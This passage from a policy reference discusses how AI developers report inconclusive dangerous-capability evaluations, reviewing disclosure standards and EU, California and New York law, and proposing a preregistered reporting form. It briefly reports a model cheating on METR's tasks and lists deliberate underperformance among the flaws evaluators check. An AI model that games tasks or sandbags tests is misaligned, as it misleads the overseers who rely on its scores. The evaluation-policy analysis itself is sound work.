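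The list would have to record which version of the model each result concerned. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests on a test of evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. If a card omitted the first result, the developer might have been hiding it or might have been describing only the model it released. Researchers who ignored versions would confuse the two.

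The pattern of omissions could help to separate several explanations:

| Explanation | What developers would omit most |
|---|---|
| Lack of space or time | Less important results, whether clear or not |
| Preference for a clear story | Inconclusive results, whichever way they lean |
| Preference for reassurance | Clear signs of danger, and inconclusive results that lean towards danger |
| Security | Results with hazardous detail, whether clear or not |

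The study need not be large if the effect is. For two groups of equal size, the number of results needed in each, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two reporting rates and $\bar p$ is their average. If developers report 80% of clear results and 50% of inconclusive ones, the study needs about 39 of each. If a typical card draws on 20 tests and a quarter of the results are inconclusive, eight cards would be enough. A smaller gap is much harder to detect. A gap of 60% against 50%, like the one in Franco and colleagues' survey experiments, would take about 390 results in each group.

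Results from the same card are not independent, because some companies publish nearly everything and others very little. The researchers should therefore compare clear and inconclusive results within each card before combining the cards. Otherwise, a company that publishes little and happened to run many small tests could make reporting look selective when it isn't.

Researchers without access to internal records could follow published tests from one model card to the next and check whether developers drop inconclusive ones more often. They could start with Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 cards from nine developers. A serious weakness of this method is that developers also drop tests for a good reason, when models saturate them. It would also miss every test that never appeared in a card. Researchers could find some of those tests by comparing outside evaluators' reports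 with the developers' accounts of the same work. They could also check Meta's safety reports, which the company has promised will explain "where our evaluations fell short".

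## What reporting standards and laws require

Nobody has made a complete count of what developers leave out, so the main safeguard against selective reporting is a rule on what they must publish. Several organisations have written voluntary standards since 2025, and the EU, California and New York have made some reporting compulsory. None of these rules has a separate category for inconclusive results, but many call for the information readers need to recognise them, such as a margin of error.

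### STREAM

STREAM is the most detailed of the voluntary standards. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger each test concerns, the scores that would settle the matter, and an example question |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the source of the answer key, and the graders' methods |
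| Elicitation | The version of the model, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and budget |
| Model performance | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How people did on the same test, or why a human comparison was not feasible |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreement about it |

Five of the criteria directly address ambiguity. In the first category, a developer should state "what evaluation results would 'rule in' or 'rule out' capabilities of concern". For full credit, it must give the score ranges, justify them and disclose whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an easy multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is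 only minor evidence that it has that skill, so further testing is needed. An easy test can therefore rule a capability out but not in, and a developer that reports this tells readers which of its results are inconclusive.

The example compares the score with the cutoff without allowing for sampling error. On such a test with 48 questions, a model with 28 right answers would score 58%, which would count as strong evidence against the capability even though the 95% interval would run from 44% to 71%. Readers can see this uncertainty because another criterion requires "confidence intervals (or other uncertainty measures)" and, for full credit, the number of runs.

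Under the standard, developers should also report results under other test conditions, or explain why they tried none. In another of its invented examples, a model scores 47.3% (interval 42.1% to 52.5%). With better tools, a larger budget and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7% (interval 58.9% to 68.5%). If the threshold were 60%, the first result would be clearly below it and the second would be inconclusive. McCaslin and colleagues hope that a habit of publishing both will discourage developers from reporting only the more convenient one.

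In the last category, a developer should state which results would have changed its conclusion. No card met this criterion in the 2025 audit by Reed and colleagues. The developer should also report "any notable uncertainties or disagreements" over what the results mean, and if there are none, it must say so explicitly. In the standard's example, the developer reports that three of eight safety team members disputed the risk rating and that a panel of three outside experts then supported it by two votes to one, so readers can see that the decision was close.

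The standard is much weaker against omission. Graders score only the tests that appear in the report, so a developer loses no points for leaving one out, and dropping a badly documented test would raise its average score. The criteria for interpretation partly address this by requiring the developer to describe other important evidence behind its conclusion. The example answer mentions tests of 12 threat scenarios that the company considers too hazardous to publish, and explains how they affected the conclusion.

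None of STREAM's 28 criteria concern the executive summary, so a card could earn full marks while its summary mentioned only the favourable results. STREAM does address evidence scattered across several documents, because information counts only if it appears in the model report itself. Anthropic would therefore get no credit for details published in a Risk Report but left out of the card.

Version 1 of the standard covers tests with set questions or tasks in biology and chemistry. It offers only preliminary advice on uplift trials, so it doesn't fully cover much of the evidence behind the hardest recent verdicts, such as Anthropic's on CB-2. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise the standard and think others could extend it to cyberattack and AI research without much difficulty.

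### Standards for outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, wrote AEF-1 to protect its members' work from outside pressure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. An evaluator should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and should have enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. It should also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. An evaluator who cannot run more tests may be unable to settle an inconclusive result.

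SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, interprets it as requiring evaluators to disclose which evaluations they ran and what results they got. Under this interpretation, an inconclusive result should appear alongside the others unless it is too sensitive to publish. SecureBio also states when it had too little access to judge some aspect of a model, and how this probably affected its conclusions. But the standard binds only the evaluators who adopt it, so a developer can still leave an evaluator's inconclusive result out of its own card.

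An evaluator that helps design a test may still lack the means to repeat it. Adan and colleagues examined joint exercises by government institutes, including one on AI agents in 2025. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the main testing, and no public document shows Kenya running a model itself. Such an institute can point out a doubtful result but may depend on others to check it. Adan and colleagues add that the organisations that drafted standards such as AEF-1 mostly had the necessary resources already.

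The institutes' own guidance does not cover ambiguous verdicts. The July 2026 document on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, along with uplift trials and red-teaming. It does recommend that evaluators who adjust a test between runs record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If published, this record would show whether a clear final score had replaced an unclear earlier one. After a meeting of the network, UK AISI reported that what evaluators should share "remains an open question".

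Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators report confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, along with any limitations, unknowns and conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the two intervals overlap.

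This conclusion is right for 83 and 87, but checking for overlap is a poor general rule. If the second model had answered 93 questions correctly, its interval would be 86% to 97%, which still overlaps with the first model's. But a ten-point gap on two separate sets of 100 questions would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. Evaluators should calculate an interval for the difference itself, or they may dismiss a real increase in a dangerous capability as noise.

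OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), by contrast, deals mainly with flaws that can make a score uninformative, however many questions the test has. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to explain how they checked for five of them: shortcuts that earn undeserved credit, refusals, contamination, broken questions and deliberate underperformance. METR found such shortcuts when it evaluated GPT-5.4. It initially estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When its staff reviewed the successes and discounted those achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours.

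OpenAI also wants evaluators to call a score a lower bound if performance is still improving when the budget runs out. In one series of cyber exercises, a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59%, and the improvement had not levelled off, so a low score from the smaller budget would have been a poor reason to rule out a capability.

OpenAI's playbook closes with a list of what reports should contain, but the list includes neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. An evaluator could follow the whole list and still leave readers unable to tell whether a score near the threshold was inconclusive. OpenAI addressed the playbook to outside evaluators and does not commit in it to following the same rules for its own cards.

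*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the large audit called *Evaluation Cards*, reviews 68 papers on how researchers report evaluations and presents a short standard form. The form lists each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method, and has space for outside risk assessments. The example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, gives a score of 25.0 on a mathematics contest with 30 questions. The choice of questions alone would make that score uncertain by about 15 points either way. The form has no column for uncertainty, though a developer could mention it in the footnotes.

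The same example has "N.A." in every field for safety tests. This is better than leaving the fields out, because readers can see that something is missing, though not why. Dhar and colleagues also propose a public procedure for challenging a developer's claims, with deadlines for the developer's reply, which would give readers a way to find out why.

### Three tiers of disclosure

All these standards let developers withhold hazardous details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* goes further and sets out which details belong where. The Forum is an industry body for leading AI developers, and its proposal reflects early thinking among its members:

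| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted experts, governments and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, private datasets |

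The Forum wants evaluators to publish limitations such as low statistical power, so readers should learn when a test was too small to support a firm conclusion. But it puts the detailed interpretation, which would show how a developer weighed conflicting results, in the second tier, along with most details of elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish the elicitation details wherever it is safe, and the Forum acknowledges that many experts favour publication. Outsiders need those details to check whether weak elicitation explains a low score.

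The Forum also notes that the right tier may depend on the result for eight kinds of information, including the main findings and the identity of the models tested. Some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk.

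This is sensible as a security policy, but it makes publication depend on the result, which is how publication bias arises. Readers would see detailed evidence for reassuring verdicts and little for alarming ones. The Forum gives no rule for inconclusive results. A developer that treats such a result as a claim of inability should disclose more than usual, while a developer that treats it as a possible danger could justify disclosing much less. Reporting that a test was inconclusive would rarely help an attacker, even where publishing the questions and answers would.

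### The law in the EU

The EU's rules come closest to a duty to report inconclusive results. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale attacks with biological weapons. Article 55 specifically requires model evaluations and adversarial testing (Dhar et al.). The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show regulators that it complies by other means.

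Signatories to the Code send a Model Report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each test, the company explains how it ran and scored the test and how it elicited the model's abilities, and provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The International Network notes that the Code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

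An inconclusive result is relevant to a model's risks, so a signatory that left one out would breach the Code. But the signatory makes the first judgment about relevance and might reasonably exclude a test it considers broken.

The Code also covers uncertainty in the verdict. A signatory must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the falsification conditions in STREAM, but they can concern later events, such as new ways of using the model, as well as test results. The signatory must also allow a safety margin for uncertainties, including weak elicitation.

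The public may see little of the report, because signatories publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office could therefore hold results that never appeared in a system card, much as the FDA's files on antidepressants held trial results that were never published. Someone with access to those results could compare them with the system cards to measure how selective the cards are.

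### The law in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a company with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The company must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries cover some models that never get a system card, but the public does not see them.

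California's SB 53 has no rule on margins of error or inconclusive results, and a summary can omit some results. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company wrote that its model lacked a capability when its staff considered the evidence inconclusive, the state's attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. A company that had explained its reasoning in the body of the model card would have a strong defence. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and employees may be the only people who know that a result is missing.

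New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from California's law mainly in its shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents (72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days), its new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and its higher fines for repeated violations.

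| | EU Code and AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers of frontier models |
| To whom | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the state |
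| Uncertainty | All relevant results, and a safety margin for uncertainty | No specific rule, but a ban on misleading statements | No specific rule |
| What companies may withhold | From the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details affecting security or public safety, if the company describes and justifies the redaction | Similar material |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

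EU and California law differ far more in their fines than in their duties. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million for each violation in California. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers for breaching the AI Act, whether or not they signed the Code of Practice.

### What happened in medicine

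Medicine has more experience with compulsory publication. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. They must do so whether the treatment worked, failed or produced an unclear result.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had posted results by the legal deadline for 41% of them and had posted any results for 64%. Regulators could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed.

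Drug companies and other industry sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had. Sponsors that ran many trials also did much better than those that ran few, probably because they had staff who handled the paperwork. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the laws apply mainly to a few large companies. People would also notice within days if one of these companies failed to publish a system card, whereas few people notice when a trial goes unreported.

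A missing result inside a card is much harder to notice. DeVito and colleagues could make their count because trials are registered, but none of the three AI laws creates a public register of tests. Outsiders can check whether a developer published a report, but not whether it is complete.

### The remaining gaps

| Standard or law | Is there a duty to report an inconclusive result? | What can still go missing |
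|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No, but each test in the report needs a margin of error, and the report must mention disagreements | A whole test, or any doubt in the executive summary |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Yes, like any other result, unless it is sensitive | The developer's own tests |
| International institutes' guidance | No mention | What a score implies about a threshold |
| Canadian guidance | No mention, but almost every evaluation needs a confidence interval | How doubt affected the verdict |
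| OpenAI's playbook | No mention, but evaluators should identify lower bounds and flawed tests | Margins of error |
| EvalCards | Optional, in the footnotes | Margins of error, and the reason for a blank |
| Frontier Model Forum's tiers | No mention, but evaluators should publish limitations such as low power | The detailed interpretation of results |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, to the AI Office, if it is relevant to systemic risk | Most of the detail, from the public's point of view |
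| California's SB 53 | No mention | Any result that the company can omit without misleading readers |
| New York's RAISE Act | No mention | Much the same as in California |

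## A disclosure standard for ambiguous results

No existing standard or law requires an AI developer to tell the public that a test of dangerous capabilities was inconclusive. The standard proposed in this reference would require it. A developer would deposit a plan before testing, fill in a form for each test, follow a few rules in the summary, and keep a dated record of later changes. Nobody has tried the standard as a whole, but most of its parts come from existing reporting standards, clinical trials and psychology.

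### Fixing the plan before the results

A developer that sees a score before deciding what it means can usually find a reason to feel reassured. Researchers in other fields guard against this with preregistration. Before collecting data, they deposit a dated description of their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis. If they later depart from the plan, readers can see that they did.

Some journals go further and offer a format called Registered Reports. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers assess a proposed study before the researchers carry it out. If they approve, the journal accepts the paper in principle. The researchers then follow the agreed procedures exactly, upload their data, materials and laboratory log, and submit the finished paper for a second review. The journal publishes the paper whatever the result, as long as the work passes quality checks and the interpretation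 is sensible.

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 Registered Reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. Researchers choose the format themselves, however, and may choose it for riskier ideas, which could also explain some of the difference. The same caution applies to the study described in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), in which reviewers rated Registered Reports above comparison papers on 19 criteria.

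Depositing a plan may not be enough. When psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration, the preregistered ones did not have a smaller share of positive results, although they typically had larger samples and more often included a power calculation. Registered Reports add outside review and a promise to publish whatever the results. That promise is what AI developers most need to copy, because they alone decide what goes into their system cards.

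Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had declared their outcomes in a public registry before publication. Other things also changed over those decades, perhaps including the supply of effective new drugs. But 12 of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported that measure instead.

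### What the plan contains

The developer would list:

- every test it intends to run on the model, and which of them are core evidence for the verdict
- the indicative threshold for each test, and where it comes from
- the number of questions, the confidence level and the way of counting refusals
- the results that would change the verdict (the falsification conditions)
- what it will do if the evidence stays inconclusive.

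McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of falsification conditions. In it, a developer would move a model to a higher risk level if the model met at least three of five conditions, one of which is a rise of 30 percentage points or more in novices' success rate. The developer shares the conditions with the UK and US government institutes before testing.

The plan should state how refusals will be counted, because the counting method can move a score across a threshold. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a template that requires researchers to specify this in advance and disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. A researcher who tried 15 prompts has not necessarily done anything wrong, but may have chosen the one that gave the expected result. In a capability test, the risk is that a developer chooses a prompt that makes the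 model look weak.

Planning also shows a developer when a bigger test would not help. Kaur calculates that even if a model gave no harmful responses to 100,000 prompts, this would only halve the odds that its rate of harmful responses is one in 70,000 rather than one in 140,000. For a harm that rare, the developer should name another kind of evidence in its plan.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, preregistered its protocol, tied each falsification condition to a particular commitment in the abstract, and listed where it departed from the plan. Before testing, an AI developer could similarly draft the sentence it will publish for each possible outcome.

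The developer would file the plan in a public registry. If the thresholds are too sensitive to publish, the developer would instead file it with a government institute or another third party, which would publish the filing date and later confirm whether the developer kept to the plan. Each model should have only one plan, with dated amendments, so that a developer can't file several and reveal whichever suits the results.

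### The form, filled in for one test

The form below is for an invented 200-question test of laboratory troubleshooting. Its numbers are either made up or calculated from the made-up ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | **Inconclusive** |
| Purpose | To see whether the model can give the practical advice that a novice would need in a laboratory |
| Role in the plan | Core evidence for the verdict on known biological weapons; plan lodged on 11 January 2027 |
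| Score | 47.0% (94 of 200), with a 95% interval of 40% to 54% |
| Indicative threshold | 50%, fixed in the plan |
| Source of the threshold | 80th percentile of 25 scientists with PhDs, with a 95% interval of 44% to 58% |
| Runs | Three, scoring 46.0%, 47.0% and 48.0% |
| Version and refusals | Helpful-only version of the final model; it refused no questions |
| Elicitation budget | 60 staff hours spent on prompts; web search; up to 50,000 tokens per question |
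| Validity problems | Ten questions had appeared online. Without them, the score is 45% (86 of 190), with an interval of 38% to 52%. On a sample of 50 questions, doubling the token limit raised the score from 46% to 50%. |
| What the result supports | With this budget, the model is unlikely to be far above the expert threshold. The result does not show that the model lacks the capability. |
| What would settle it | The next round of an uplift trial, with 140 novices in each group |
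| Until then | Treat the model as over the capability threshold |
| Deadline | 10 August 2027 |

The purpose comes near the top because readers need it to judge the rest. ISED likewise recommends that evaluators state why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to.

The developer would use the sorting rule described earlier to choose the outcome. If it had based the interval only on the spread of the three runs, it could have reported a margin of about one point and called the result clear.

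The two validity problems bias the score in opposite directions. Neither changes the outcome, but a reader who knew about only one could misjudge whether the score was likely to be too high or too low.

The most useful entry may be the one on what evidence would settle the matter. If the model's true score is 47%, the developer would need about 2,200 questions for an 80% chance of an interval wholly below 50%. Even then, the threshold would remain uncertain, because it comes from only 25 scientists. An uplift trial costs more but addresses a better question. With 140 people in each group, it would have 80% power to detect a rise in success from 20% to 35%. If the model made no difference, the trial would also be large enough to rule out a rise of that size.

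A test of this size has 80% power only if the model's true score is about 40% or lower, so a developer that expected a higher score should have planned the trial from the beginning.

### Rules for the summary

A reader who never opens the body of the card should still learn that the result was inconclusive. For the invented test, the two summaries might read:

| Misleading | Fair |
|---|---|
| The model scored below the expert threshold on laboratory troubleshooting. | The model scored 47% on laboratory troubleshooting (95% interval 40% to 54%), against an expert threshold of 50%. We cannot tell which side it is on, and are treating it as over the capability threshold until a trial reports in August. |

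The misleading version is true, and a writer could produce it without meaning to deceive. The detailed version is much longer, so the standard cannot require that much detail for every test. Instead, the developer would report how many of the tests in its plan had each outcome, and name only the inconclusive results with scores within ten points of their indicative thresholds. The ten-point margin is arbitrary, and the developer could use a different one if it set it beforehand.

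For the invented model, the count might read: "Of nine planned biology tests, one result was above its threshold, four were below, three were inconclusive and one was uninformative." The count would include abandoned and withheld tests. A developer could still make its results look better by planning many tests that were certain to come out "below", so it has to identify in the plan which tests are core evidence, and the summary would count those separately.

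The developer would state its confidence in the verdict, such as a 60% chance that the model is below the capability threshold. Such numbers can be badly wrong, but outsiders can check a developer's 60% judgments against later evidence, which they cannot do with a phrase like "we believe". The developer would also say how many reviewers of the evidence disagreed with the verdict, and why.

### After publication

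The developer would date every correction and make it in all copies of the summary. For each retired test, the developer would say why it was retired and give its last score. Reuel and colleagues' reporting system has a field for whether a benchmark is in use, out of date or superseded. Their software fills in many other fields automatically, but this one stays empty unless someone fills it in.

A correct verdict can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. In the invented case, the developer assumed a limit of 50,000 tokens per question. If it later sold a version with ten times that limit, the result would lapse and the developer would have to repeat the test.

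### A trial that reported its doubts

The closest real example is an uplift trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers registered the trial before the participants started, and registered the statistical plan later, but before the analysts knew who had been in which group.

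The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Whether this result counts as inconclusive depends on the threshold for an effect that matters. A rough interval for the effect of the models runs from 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher. A post by a member of the trial team for METR (2026) gives a 15-point rise as an example of a finding that would matter for policy. The trial rules out a rise that large, but not a doubling of the success rate. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the data could therefore call the result either clear or inconclusive.

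Hong and colleagues reported the trial's weaknesses. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, but fewer did, so the trial had far less statistical power than planned. They disclosed that they had relaxed the success criterion for one task after the trial ended but before they knew who was in which group. They also labelled as post hoc the analysis that pooled all five tasks, which suggested the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

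The trial paper's abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That is a fair description of the difference in percentage points, but it is too firm given the ratio. Active Site, which ran the trial, includes a plain-language summary in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that reports both the lack of a significant advantage on the hardest measure and the positive trend.

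The result was useful even though it left much open. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of these participants' biological risk estimates narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They received both at once, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the trial.

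### Objections

Critics may worry that published weaknesses will help attackers. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, a test's limitations would be public anyway, and the developer could leave the questions and the best prompts out of the card. If even the score is too sensitive, the developer would count the test as withheld, and an outside assessor would confirm that the developer had shared the result and followed the plan. The Forum's member companies already use outside assessments, where appropriate, to confirm claims about capabilities and safeguards (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Charnock and colleagues point out that readers can judge such findings better if they know what access the assessor had and what limitations it faced.

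If a developer announces that a model is close to a threshold, attackers learn which model to try first. Keeping the stronger safeguards on until the developer settles the question reduces this risk but does not remove it, especially if someone steals the model.

"Inconclusive" could also become an excuse for never deciding, so every inconclusive result in core evidence needs a default action and a deadline. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), partly does this by committing the company to in-depth tests if preliminary ones cannot rule out a dangerous capability. The quoted passage gives no deadline for finishing those tests or plan for how the company will treat the model in the meantime.

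The right default depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. In the METR post, the trial team member argues that a few months at higher risk may be tolerable for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the company can tighten its safeguards later. It cannot do that for a model that anyone can download, so a developer should not release such a model while core evidence is inconclusive. Safeguards can also block legitimate biologists, and the deadline prevents a precaution from continuing indefinitely without review. If the deadline passes without a clear result, the developer should publish the reason and a new date, and keep the default in place.

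The most serious objection is that candid companies would look worse than silent ones. A card that lists three inconclusive biology tests could attract bad headlines, while a competitor that ran no biology tests has nothing to list. Only common rules can fix this, and voluntary ones may spread slowly. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015. Reuel and colleagues add that forms people have to fill in by hand have rarely caught on. Regulators could speed up adoption by requiring every large developer to report the count by outcome, and anyone who compares models could print "not reported" beside the names of those that leave it out. Until that happens, the first developers to adopt the standard would be at a disadvantage.

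The form should take little time, even if developers object that they have none to spare, because staff can write the purpose, threshold and planned analysis before the model is ready, and software can fill in the scores. If time is short, staff should start with the tests that matter most to the verdict. According to UK AISI, France's evaluation institute similarly advises first working out which results are relevant to the decision.

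Settling an inconclusive result is much slower. The novice trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The METR post therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to help interpret the quicker tests run on each new model. Most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place. The invented developer's August deadline is realistic only if such a series already exists. Even then, the company may have replaced the tested model, and someone would have to judge how far the results apply to its successor.

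Finally, an interval can make a poor test look scientific. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that scores may rise while the ability they are meant to represent remains uncertain. In the novice trial, for example, the researchers had picked models that did well on biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA, but the models helped little on the main outcome. Even perfect intervals on those benchmarks would not have predicted this. Kaur separates three requirements, of which an interval addresses only the first: the test must be large enough, its questions must resemble real use, and good behaviour on them must carry over to other questions.

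This is a good reason to put validity problems and the supported claim on the form, but the form should still include the interval. A test can be both invalid and too small, and readers need to know about both problems. If the doubts about validity are serious enough, the developer should call the result uninformative and give the interval only for the record.

### Which parts have been tried

Preregistration is the best-tested part of the standard, though most of that testing has been outside AI companies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study is an exception, since its researchers set an equivalence margin of two percentage points in advance and reported every departure from their plan.

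| Part | Where people have tried it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plan before testing | Clinical trials, psychology, the novice trial, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, *Frontier Lag* | Whether a developer can keep to one during a release |
| Falsification conditions | *Frontier Lag*; an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues | Their use in a system card's verdict |
| Intervals and number of runs | Some results in system cards and outside reports | Full coverage of one developer's tests |
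| Four outcomes and a count in the summary | Nowhere | Whether different people would sort the same results alike |
| Stated confidence | Forecasts for the novice trial | Whether developers' estimates would be accurate |
| Recorded dissent | An invented example from McCaslin and colleagues | Whether staff would disagree openly if the public could read about it |
| Default action with a deadline | In part, in one company's framework | Whether a company would meet the deadline |
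| Dated corrections | OpenAI's card for Astra | Carrying each correction into every summary |

Researchers could test two of the new parts cheaply and without any developer's help. They could ask two teams to fill in the forms separately for a published system card, and record how long it took and how often the teams chose the same outcome. They could also repeat Boutron and colleagues' experiment on spin, which involved 300 clinicians, with journalists and policy staff. Half would read the misleading summary of the troubleshooting test, half would read the fair one, and all would estimate the chance that the model is over the threshold. If both groups gave the same answer, the fair summary's extra length would not be justified.
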